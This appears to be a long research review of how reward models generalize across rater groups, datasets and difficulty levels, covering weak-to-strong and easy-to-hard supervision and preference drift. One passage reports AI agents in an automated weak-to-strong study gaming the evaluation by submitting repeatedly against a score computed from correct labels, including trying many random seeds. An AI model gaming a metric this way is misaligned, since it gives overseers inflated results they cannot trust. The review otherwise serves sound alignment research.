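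Some kinds of help make raters worse at judging answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. The paper measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when an explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when the explanation covered both merits and faults.

Assistance can therefore make some hard pairs easy to judge, but a developer still needs to know which ones. Agreement among assisted raters is not enough to show this, because they may all have relied on a tool that missed an error.

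### Whether an informed label always exists

For some prompts, an informed label may not exist. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the texts were similar. For example, no fact determines whether a eulogy that mentions the dead man's drinking is better than one that leaves it out.

Information might change what people value as well as what they believe. The label a rater would give after learning the relevant facts could then depend on which facts they learned first. The swapped choices in Wu's experiment make this more plausible. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown the other response as their choice, and praised it as specific and accurate despite its factual errors. Wu cites earlier studies in which such swaps influenced people's later choices, including how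 they intended to vote. Giving raters more time and facts might likewise create a new preference instead of revealing an existing one.

Lang and Forré's distinction suggests a partial answer, which is to correct only a person's beliefs about the response and keep their weights fixed. For the necklace question, this would correct the belief that sterling silver never tarnishes but leave a dislike of lists unchanged. However, this requires stable weights, and Wu's results cast doubt on those. Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator with fixed values, and suggest that a written specification of how the model should behave could play that role.

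Even in mathematics and physics, some judgments depend on convention. Some disputes between AI judges and human graders were about whether a mathematics olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Chandra and colleagues found two physics problems whose conventions were not fully specified, and they accepted more than one answer. In such cases, a stated standard can settle the label.

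Many prompts involve both questions of fact and questions of preference. Suppose two responses advise a patient on whether to have an operation, and one overstates the success rate. An informed label can correct for that error. But two patients who know the true rate may still choose differently because one is more afraid of surgery. If a developer's users became more cautious than the raters were, the developer would face an ordinary preference shift.

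## How much of a drop between datasets comes from inputs and how much from labels

Reward models usually lose accuracy when developers test them on a preference dataset other than the one used in training. The drop alone doesn't show whether the cause is unfamiliar text or new raters who want different things, because the prompts, the source of the responses, the instructions and the raters all change together.

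### Six datasets and their labels

Le and colleagues measured such losses while studying weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They tested whether the strong model would still do well on another dataset, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choosing between two responses |
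| HelpSteer3 | Several people per pair, grading how much better one response is |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores on several qualities |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choosing between two responses |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choices of the safer response, which its creators describe as human preferences |
| RAIL | Scores on several responsible-AI criteria (Le and colleagues do not say who gave them) |

For each dataset, a small teacher model was trained on half of the training pairs with the dataset's own labels, which the paper calls gold labels. The teacher then labeled the other half, and a larger student model was trained on those labels. The Llama teacher had 1 billion parameters, the Qwen teacher had 1.7 billion, and both students had 8 billion.

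Three metrics compare the student with its teacher. If S is the training dataset, T is another dataset and A is pairwise accuracy, they are

weak-to-strong raw gain: WRG = A_student(S) − A_teacher(S)

absolute out-of-distribution gain: AOG = A_student(T) − A_teacher(T)

net transfer score: NTS = AOG − max(0, A_teacher(S) − A_student(S)).

NTS penalizes a student whose gains on other datasets come with a loss on its training dataset. One Llama student, trained with a method that encourages confident predictions, scored 2.1 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 8.1 points above it on Anthropic Helpful, so its NTS was 5.9.

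These metrics don't measure how much accuracy a student loses when it is tested on a different dataset. The plain student trained on HelpSteer3 had a positive AOG on Anthropic Helpful, but only because its 54.4% accuracy there was slightly higher than the teacher's 53.0%. So Le and colleagues also compared each student with a strong model trained on gold labels from the test dataset. On average, the plain students scored 1.01 points below this reference when tested on the dataset they were trained on and 6.37 points below it when tested on a different one.

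A strong model trained on gold labels from the original dataset would still trail the reference by 5.22 points. Training it on the teacher's labels instead widens the gap by another 1.15 points, to 6.37. About four fifths of the gap is therefore not due to weak supervision.

The paper's remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty to the training loss when the student's internal representation of a response moves away from the one in a frozen copy of the original model. This reduced the second part from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the total deficit was still 5.45 points.

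### What the accuracies rule out

The gold-label models give a clearer view of the move itself, since no teacher is involved. For Llama on the helpfulness datasets, their accuracies were:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 lost 18 points when it was tested on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself reached only 72.6% there, so almost 7 of those points reflect labels that are harder to predict. The other 11.7 come from training on a different dataset.

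The average drop over both model families was 6.4 points for moves between human and GPT-4 labels, and 12.5 points for moves between the two datasets with human labels. This suggests that the difference between human and AI raters isn't the main problem. Rater differences could still contribute to the larger drop, because two groups of people can also want different things. The inputs differ greatly too. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful.

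On harmlessness, scores fell by an average of only 2.0 points when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, compared with 8.4 points on helpfulness. The drop was smaller partly because some models outscored those trained on the test dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, while the one trained on RAIL scored 96.5%. In both model families, models trained on Anthropic Harmless also outscored those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on this test. In the other direction, the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 64.9% on Anthropic Harmless, 7.7 points below the Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless.

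If the two groups of raters had opposite preferences about everything, transfer should have failed in both directions. But the raters might agree about PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs and disagree about Anthropic's, or Anthropic's pairs might just be harder for a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to judge. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate such causes.

### Shortcuts that look like changed preferences

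A reward model can also fail on a new dataset because it learned a shortcut peculiar to the old one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in PRISM and in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model separately on 25 random subsets, with each pair of responses included in 20 subsets and left out of five. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the right answer, minus the average for models trained without it. If these averages are 90% and 40%, the score is 0.5.

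The team then used a second model to predict these scores from features of the responses and the dataset. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the strongest predictor was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognize the styles of models that people usually liked. They did much worse on unfamiliar pairs in which people had preferred a less popular model's response, and could get such pairs right only by memorizing them. They also favored long responses and ones that complied with the request, even where people had preferred the other response.

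Suppose a developer moves a reward model from PRISM to Community Alignment, where one language model writes all the responses to a given prompt. Differences in style between language models no longer help the reward model pick the preferred response, so its accuracy falls even if both groups of raters have identical preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly observed lower accuracy within PRISM on pairs whose responses came from the same model.

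The shortcut of picking the longer response cannot alone explain the drops between Le and colleagues' datasets. The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 56% of pairs in the other two helpfulness datasets. A reward model that always picked the longer response would therefore lose at most 3 points between datasets, far less than the 12.5 points lost in moves between the two human-labeled datasets.

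One of the shortcuts may be a real difference in preferences. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave, and their English proficiency and topics were similar to other users'. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artifact of recruitment, but less educated users may like different responses.

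The features explained only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorization scores, and the team presents its results as associations rather than causes. The results make shortcuts a plausible explanation for cross-dataset losses, but the team did not test models across datasets, so it did not measure how much of those losses shortcuts explain.

### Filling in the missing combinations

To separate the effect of inputs from the effect of labels, a developer needs old and new pairs, each labeled by both the old and the new raters. Most cross-dataset tests have only two of these four combinations. For HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, the missing ones are HelpSteer3's annotators judging UltraFeedback's pairs and GPT-4 judging HelpSteer3's pairs using the UltraFeedback protocol. Lin and colleagues' controlled tests include one of the combinations that most tests lack, new text with labels from the old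 source.

Suppose a reward model trained on old pairs and old labels has these accuracies:

| | Old raters' labels | New raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts and responses | 80% | 70% |
| New prompts and responses | 74% | 60% |

Accuracy drops 20 points, from 80% to 60%. The split between inputs and labels depends on which we change first, and neither order is more correct. If we change the inputs first, accuracy falls to 74% and then to 60%, so inputs account for 6 points and labels for 14. If we change the labels first, it falls to 70% and then to 60%, so each accounts for 10.

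The two answers differ because the changes interact. If their effects added up, accuracy after both changes would be 80 − 6 − 10 = 64%, not 60%. The other 4 points are lost only when both the inputs and the raters change. For example, the new raters might dislike comparison tables, which are rare in the old responses and common in the new ones. Their dislike would then lower accuracy by 10 points on old pairs and 14 on new ones.

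Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide such a loss using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all orders of the factors. Here, inputs get (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and labels get (14 + 10) / 2 = 12. The result doesn't depend on the order, but it hides the interaction by splitting it equally between the factors. A developer who can fix only one problem would do better to look at all four accuracies. If the reward model learned nothing about tables from new labels on old text, those labels could recover at most 10 of the 14 points.

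The interaction is also the hardest part to measure. With 1,000 separate pairs in each cell, the 6-point loss from new inputs has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 4-point interaction combines the errors of all four cells, so its standard error is about 2.8 points, and it could easily be due to chance. Having both groups label the same pairs would usually reduce this error.

### Estimating a combination that nobody collected

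In most fields, the missing combinations don't exist. Nobody can observe whether a patient treated in hospital B would have returned to hospital under hospital A's conditions. Statisticians therefore estimate the missing number by reweighting old data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the standard formula, which changes the inputs first:

new loss − old loss = (E_new[Z₀] − E_old[Z₀]) + E_new[Z₁ − Z₀].

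Z₀ and Z₁ are the average losses for a given input under the old and new labeling rules, and E_new and E_old are averages over the new and old inputs. With error rate as the loss, this gives the split of 6 and 14.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new labeling rules on inputs that are common in both settings. They weight each input in proportion to pq / (p + q), where p is its old frequency and q its new one, and measure the change in labels on this weighted mix. They get the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since the inputs it can't classify confidently are the ones the two settings share.

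The earlier example with comparison tables shows how much the choice of mix matters. Tables appeared in 10% of old pairs and 50% of new ones, and the new raters changed the model's accuracy only on those pairs, from 60% to 40%. The loss that each method attributes to labels is:

| Pairs used to compare the rules | Share with tables | Loss from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs | 10% | 2.0 points |
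| Shared mix | 21% | 4.1 points |
| New pairs | 50% | 10.0 points |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A developer deciding whether to collect new labels for next year's product should use the last one, since it describes the pairs the product will score. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little when they defined the shared mix in other ways, but their method needs some overlap between the datasets. A classifier could probably tell most HelpSteer3 pairs from Anthropic Helpful pairs by length alone, which would leave few to compare.

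Averages can also hide where the loss occurs. Singh and colleagues test whether changed inputs cause any sufficiently large subgroup to lose more than a chosen amount, and do the same for changed labels. They then look for a few variables that could explain the loss. In the example, this should lead the developer to the pairs with tables, where the change in labels accounts for a 20-point drop.

Unlike hospitals, developers of reward models can collect the missing labels directly, by having the old raters judge new pairs. This works if the raters are still available and their preferences haven't changed. The raters should also relabel some old pairs at the same time, to check whether their preferences have changed.

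The instructions and the labeling format should stay the same too. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who rated responses one at a time sometimes favored a different response from people who ranked the pair side by side. If the new raters also used a new format, the measured effect of changing raters would include the effect of changing the format. *AIR* (2025) varies annotations, prompts and response pairs separately, but it measures how well a language model performs after training on them, not how much accuracy a reward model loses between datasets.

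### Subtracting ordinary disagreement

Relabeling also needs a baseline for ordinary disagreement. Suppose the new raters relabel 1,000 old pairs and reverse 32% of the labels, while the old raters relabel another 1,000 and reverse 25%. Only the excess of 7 points is evidence of a difference between the groups. Its standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 points, so the excess is probably not chance.

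The baseline must come from the same kind of pairs. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat their choices 32% of the time. Using that rate as the baseline would eliminate the whole excess, but the rate has a standard error of at least 5 points and only covers people repeating their own judgments. If different members of the old group normally judge each pair, the baseline should also compare different members. Otherwise, ordinary variation within the group will look like a difference between groups.

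AI raters need a baseline too, because the same model can give different verdicts on the same case. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the language model Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from the benchmark MT-Bench. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs contradicted each other at least 26% of the time.

The standard error of 2 points assumes that labels are independent, but one person's labels tend to reflect that person's habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes a dataset in which one annotator gave low scores 59.2% of the time and another gave high scores 79.2% of the time. If each rater labels m pairs and the correlation between any two of a rater's reversals is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

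The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues. At that rate, 15 people could label 1,000 pairs. With a correlation of just 0.05 between labels from the same rater, the variance would be 4.3 times as large and the standard error would rise to 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the 7-point excess would then run from about −1 to 15, which includes zero. With 200 raters labeling five pairs each, the standard error would be only 2.2 points. Recruiting more raters is therefore much better than giving the same few people more pairs.

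### Careless raters or different preferences

A genuine 7-point excess can have more than one cause. Suppose about 85% of the old raters favor the same response on every pair, which produces the 25% baseline. The new raters might have the same favorites but choose less carefully, with only about 75% picking the favorite. Or they might be as consistent as the old raters but favor the other response on 14% of pairs. Either change would produce 32% reversals and lower a reward model's accuracy on old pairs from 80% to about 72%, if the changed favorites are unrelated to the model's errors. Retraining the model to rank responses differently would make sense only in the second case.

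Having two new raters label each pair would distinguish the two cases. Careless raters would contradict each other on 37% of pairs, and consistent ones on 25%. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, build this comparison into a single number. They start from kappa, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. They then divide the kappa between groups by the geometric mean of the kappas within each group:

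normalized agreement = κ_between / √(κ_old × κ_new).

If chance disagreement is 50%, kappa is 0.36 between the groups and 0.50 among the old raters. If the new raters are careless, their kappa is 0.26 and normalized agreement is 1.0, which gives no sign that the groups favor different responses. If the new raters are consistent, their kappa is 0.50 and normalized agreement is 0.72.

Wong and colleagues applied this to judgments of facial expressions by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who all used the same videos and labeling form. For "awe", the kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.08, but raters within each city hardly agreed either, so the normalized figure was 0.69. For "contentment", raters agreed fairly well within Mexico City (0.45) and within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. A developer who looked only at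 agreement between cities might conclude that the populations differed on both emotions, when most of the apparent difference for awe was noise.

The reversal rate cannot reveal a change in preference on pairs where the old raters were evenly split, because new labels will contradict old ones half the time whatever the new raters prefer. These checks also cannot show why groups differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who consistently misread the question will still pass a consistency check.

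Published comparisons of raters on preference data rarely allow this kind of analysis. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study of summaries by Stiennon and colleagues in which researchers agreed with labelers 77% of the time (±2 points) and with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These figures give no sign that the two groups had different standards. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. They gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs; the rest involved ties. Two experts might have given opposite verdicts just as often.

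## Whether accuracy on answers raters can judge predicts accuracy on those they cannot

A developer could avoid raters' mistakes on hard answers by training the reward model only on pairs that people judge reliably, such as two short proofs. The developer would then rely on the model to apply the same standard to research proofs. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, give the example of training on requests for a healthy grocery list and then scoring attempts to advance AI safety research.

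If accuracy on easy pairs is a good guide to accuracy on hard ones, ordinary fixed-label tests cover most of what matters. Otherwise, answers that raters cannot judge need their own tests. The evidence as of 2026 is mixed. Models often carry over what they learn from easy questions to harder ones, but *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no method that achieved this reliably when some other feature of the text was more prominent to the model than truth.

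### Easy pairs fit several rules

In most pairs of short proofs, the correct one also reads better, and a beginner would pick it. A reward model can get nearly all of these pairs right by learning to recognize correctness, readability or whatever beginners like. In the earlier example, a reward model that reproduced raters' labels matched informed labels on 99% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. On a test of 1,000 easy pairs, it would therefore disagree with a model that had learned the informed labels on about ten.

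The training data alone does not determine which rule a reward model learns. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting model, with the same comparisons and loss, and the two types rated synonyms of "yes" and "no" in nearly opposite ways.

To find out which rule a reward model has learned, a developer needs pairs on which the candidate rules pick different responses. These pairs can still be easy to check. For example, a pair might contain a smooth ten-line proof that divides by zero and a clumsy one that is correct. The labels follow correctness, as in training, so the labelling rule is fixed, and a model that had learned to reward readability instead would fail the test. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) likewise describes training on easy examples with correct labels as a classic covariate shift problem. However,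 the test covers only rules that the developer thought of.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 3.1, an open language model. For their easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to identify the larger of two things. They then tested whether the probe could identify the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school math problem. In each pair, they altered one randomly chosen solution by adding punctuation, changing the tense or having a character in the prompt agree with it. The altered solution was correct half the time, so a probe that followed the alteration would do no better than guessing.

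All the existing methods the team tried did significantly worse on its datasets than on ones without such complications. Performance dropped more when the added feature was more prominent to the model. In another dataset, each political statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

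Some of the methods use no labels and search for answers that are consistent with each other. Combining these methods with easy labels sometimes helped, but not reliably. They also cannot find a preference that the language model doesn't associate with quality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset in which the preferred poem is always the one that mentions the sun. Without labels, the paper's method did no better than random guessing. A dislike of lists might be just as hard to find.

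Clymer and colleagues had seen similar failures in reward models in 2023. They built 69 distribution shifts, each of which trains a reward model on one dataset and tests it on another. Six of their eight categories make the two datasets very different, in the skill they require, the quality of the responses, the difficulty, the resemblance to internet text, the language or format, or the context. The other two probe for particular wrong rules, such as imitating a human-like persona or relying on a cue like length. The main metric is elicitation:

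El = S / T.

S is accuracy on the test dataset after training on the other dataset, and T is the best accuracy the team got by training on the same kind of data as the test dataset. Dividing S by T distinguishes a model that applies the wrong rule from one that lacks the knowledge.

Results in the first six categories were often good. After training on Python programming tasks, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that training on history would have given about 97%. After training on easy Raven matrices (pattern-completion puzzles), it scored 75% on much harder ones, only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The paper calls this 75% accuracy in one place and elicitation in another.

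On the probing tests, by contrast, reward models often preferred answers that disobeyed the prompt. One prompt, simplified here, asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The models also preferred answers that repeated common misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instructions explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a rule that needs no training and picks the response that is more predictable under the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs but chose the right response on only 66%.

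One explanation is that predictable answers were usually right in training, so the models learned to favor them as a shortcut. But the reward models' mistakes matched the shortcut's only slightly more often when it had worked well in training, and the team doubts this explanation. It suggests instead that models more readily learn features common in internet text, such as an agreeable tone, but calls its evidence for this weak. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate in the first six categories but not, on average, in the two probing ones.

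The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 shifts that the team chose partly because ordinary training did badly on them. Even the best of seven training methods scored close to chance or below it on six of the 15. Because of this selection, the results don't tell us how often reward models fail in general.

The benchmark is better evidence that high accuracy on familiar data can mislead. When training and test data were of the same kind, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for the method that did best on the shifts. On the shifts, ordinary fine-tuning raised elicitation by 4 points over the untrained rule, and the best method raised it by 12. Matching T on every shift would have raised it by about 48.

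### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Difficulty is the shift that matters most here, and Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied it in the most detail. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them. The formula was the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model, with the question as the opponent:

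P(model answers correctly) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty).

One study split each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained seven language models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes the models did worse than with no training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. Models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did not generalize to hard ones.

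Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had been more optimistic. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, measured after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without training. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the training consisted of about ten worked examples in the prompt. For college science questions, the result was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Training on easy data could even give better results on hard questions than training on hard data when the hard data had more labeling errors, as when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

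These findings may be compatible. Hase and colleagues mostly defined difficulty by human standards, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, while Kordi and colleagues used models' own results and found that the two kinds of measure barely correlate. In one math dataset, problems with more steps were harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another the two were almost unrelated (−0.08). A set of questions that people find easy therefore probably includes many that models find hard, and training on it would cover a wider range of difficulty for models than the label "easy" suggests.

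Difficulty for people is the right measure for a developer worried about raters, so the results of Hase and colleagues are more relevant. But both papers tested how well language models answer questions, rather than how well reward models judge answers.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on solutions to competition math problems from levels 1 to 3 of five difficulty levels, in most cases with a label for each step. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model's scores determined how much each solution counted in a vote on the answer. This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on levels 1 to 3.

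Their reinforcement learning results are less encouraging. In one series, the language model solved 28.2% of easy problems and 12.2% of hard ones before reinforcement learning. The best run, which used the easy-trained reward model on problems of all levels, raised these figures to 45.4% and 14.9%. The 2.7-point gain on hard problems amounts to about seven problems out of some 260. In a second series, with better training data, a different algorithm lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7% when the team added hard problems to the training. So the reward models were useful for choosing among solutions to hard problems, but there is little evidence that training with them helps a model solve such problems.

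Burns and colleagues found a clearer failure in chess. They trained language models to find the best first move in puzzles with a difficulty rating of 800 or less. The models improved on average, and in some cases the improvement extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as without this training, or slightly worse.

### Learning from a rater who makes mistakes

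The experiments described so far leave the hard items out of training. Burns and colleagues kept them in and gave them imperfect labels, as happens when people rate answers they can't fully judge. In place of a human rater, a weak language model labeled the training data for a stronger one. Le and colleagues later used the same setup to study transfer between datasets.

The measure of success is

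performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 62%, PGR is 0.1. A student that copies the weak model perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of zero.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first on the unlabeled text of the prompts and responses added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues could reach 30% to 40% if they also stopped training when accuracy against the correct labels was highest, but a developer without those labels would not know when to stop.

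A more recent experiment achieved a much higher PGR on preference data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a model an eighth of its size. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

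A PGR of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if it carried over to other settings. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which is calculated using the correct labels. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds. One of the agents' methods had reached a PGR of 0.78, but when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 and preference data from production, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough. They also note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with.

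### Why the pattern of mistakes matters

If raters mislabel 20% of pairs at random, most labels on every kind of pair are still right, so a student with enough data can learn the correct rule and outdo its raters. Suppose instead that the wrong proof reads better in 20% of pairs, and that raters mislabel all of these pairs and no others. A student that fits the labels will then repeat the raters' errors and be 80% accurate, as they are. If the ceiling is 100%, PGR is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the raters are equally accurate in both.

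Burns and colleagues confirmed this in small experiments. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor was a simpler version of the student, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student improved little on its labels. In the most extreme version, they added the weak model's verdict to every prompt as someone's opinion, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

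Another experiment used a training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions. For the largest students, up to three quarters of the training target was the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. This raised PGR on ordinary language tasks to about 0.8, but PGR was only 0.046 when the prompt included the verdict.

Human raters' mistakes are probably more systematic than random. People who cannot follow a proof tend to judge it by the same cues, such as fluency and confidence. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what a person would wrongly approve of. Clymer and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their reward models preferred common misconceptions without any training on labels that favored them.

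Burns and colleagues, however, found that larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to do so. This is reassuring about errors made by small language models. But the researchers warn that future models will be better at imitating people than the students in the study were at imitating weak models, so the results may be too optimistic.

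### Whether easy labels avoid the problem

The main attraction of easy-to-hard training over weak-to-strong training is that if the training set contains only pairs that people judge correctly, the model has no human mistakes to copy. But the developer has to know which pairs people judge correctly. In the earlier example, raters preferred the readable proof with the hidden error 90% of the time. A developer who kept only pairs with strong agreement would keep that pair and treat its incorrect label as reliable.

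Burns and colleagues tried a similar filter, training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but no longer helped when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Their weak models were also well calibrated, so the labels they were more confident in were more likely to be correct. Human raters who overlook an error, however, may be just as confident as those who have checked.

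Experts could find and remove such pairs from the easy set. This would be expensive but possible, because by assumption someone can judge these answers. However, the reward model could still learn readability from the remaining pairs, since readability and correctness would agree on a larger share of them. The developer would do better to keep the misleading pairs and correct their labels.

### What analogies can show

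All of these experiments have correct labels for the hard items. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts them to questions people have already labeled reliably, and that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. Researchers also use the labels to choose among methods and to notice when a method has failed, which they could not do for answers that no one can judge. Even an accurate report of the best method's success therefore overstates what a developer would achieve without labels.

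The usual defense of testing reward models on answers raters can judge is that nothing better is available, because people cannot check whether a model is right about the hardest answers. Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which engineers use to study aircraft parts before anyone flies with them. They also found that results on smaller models predicted results on larger ones. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of a 13-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.95.

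The analogy held across model sizes, but wind tunnels are useful because engineers know which physical quantities have to match, and there is no comparable theory of how reward models generalize. Failures are therefore more informative than successes. A method that tracks punctuation instead of truth on grade-school math should not be trusted with research proofs, but a method may pass because the test contained no misleading feature or because the gap in difficulty was small.

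Some analogies are still much closer than others. In a close one, the training labels should contain the kinds of mistakes that people make, and the strong model should be able to predict those mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise today's strongest models, to check whether the results resemble those with weak models as raters. The test should also include many pairs on which the raters' mistakes lead them to prefer the wrong response. Researchers should not use the correct labels to choose the method or decide when to stop training.

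The correct labels should also come from somewhere other than human judgment. Clymer and colleagues concede that a model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgments, so a good score cannot show whether the model would go beyond those judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task without this weakness, in which the model is given two blog posts and must identify which one a man wrote and which one a woman wrote. Language models are far better at this than people, and the dataset records the correct answers. A developer could train a model on people's guesses and test it against those answers.

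Clymer and colleagues point out that good average accuracy is not enough, because a reward model also has to withstand reward hacking. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but left training a language model against them to future work.

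## Experiments that change the labeling rule and keep the inputs

Comparisons between groups of human raters seldom show exactly how the groups differ. Researchers who want a known change in preferences can create one by labeling some pairs of responses by one rule and similar pairs by another. They then train a model on the first set and test it on the second. If the prompts and responses in both sets come from the same source, only the change of rule can explain a large loss of accuracy.

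Most of these experiments test training methods meant to withstand changed preferences. They usually train a language model with DPO. Some then measure how accurately its implicit reward predicts the new labels, and others measure how the model's responses score under the new rule. Few test an explicit reward model.

### Preferences that drift over time

An early example is non-stationary DPO, which *Right Now, Wrong Then* introduced in 2024. It lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on time:

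P(first preferred at time t) = sigmoid(r1(t) − r2(t)).

To estimate the scores at the present time T, training multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest time step counts in full, and one from 50 steps earlier counts 8% as much.

The team created three datasets that each cover 100 time steps. In the first, answers to survey questions about global issues gradually shift from matching American opinion to matching opinion in Brazil, Japan or Germany. In the second, the reward model PairRM labels pairs from UltraFeedback until a set time step, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labels them afterwards. The third uses Anthropic's harmlessness data, and its labels change from following a helpfulness score to following a safety score. The survey questions repeat at every step, and the team randomly assigned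 the pairs in the other two datasets to time steps. The labels therefore change over time, but the mix of prompts and responses does not.

The team trained Llama 2 on each dataset and tested its implicit reward on labels from the final step. On the survey questions, accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference, so treating the date as one more input did not solve the problem in practice.

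On UltraFeedback, the team varied the share of pairs on which the two labeling models disagreed from 50% to 100%. When that share was high and the change came late, leaving ordinary DPO with mostly old labels to learn from, discounting beat it by as much as 20 points. With 70% or fewer of the pairs reversed, discounting only matched ordinary DPO on this dataset, though it helped at 70% on the harmlessness data. These simulated reversal rates are several times higher than the 9.2% rate between Jha's experts and crowdworkers.

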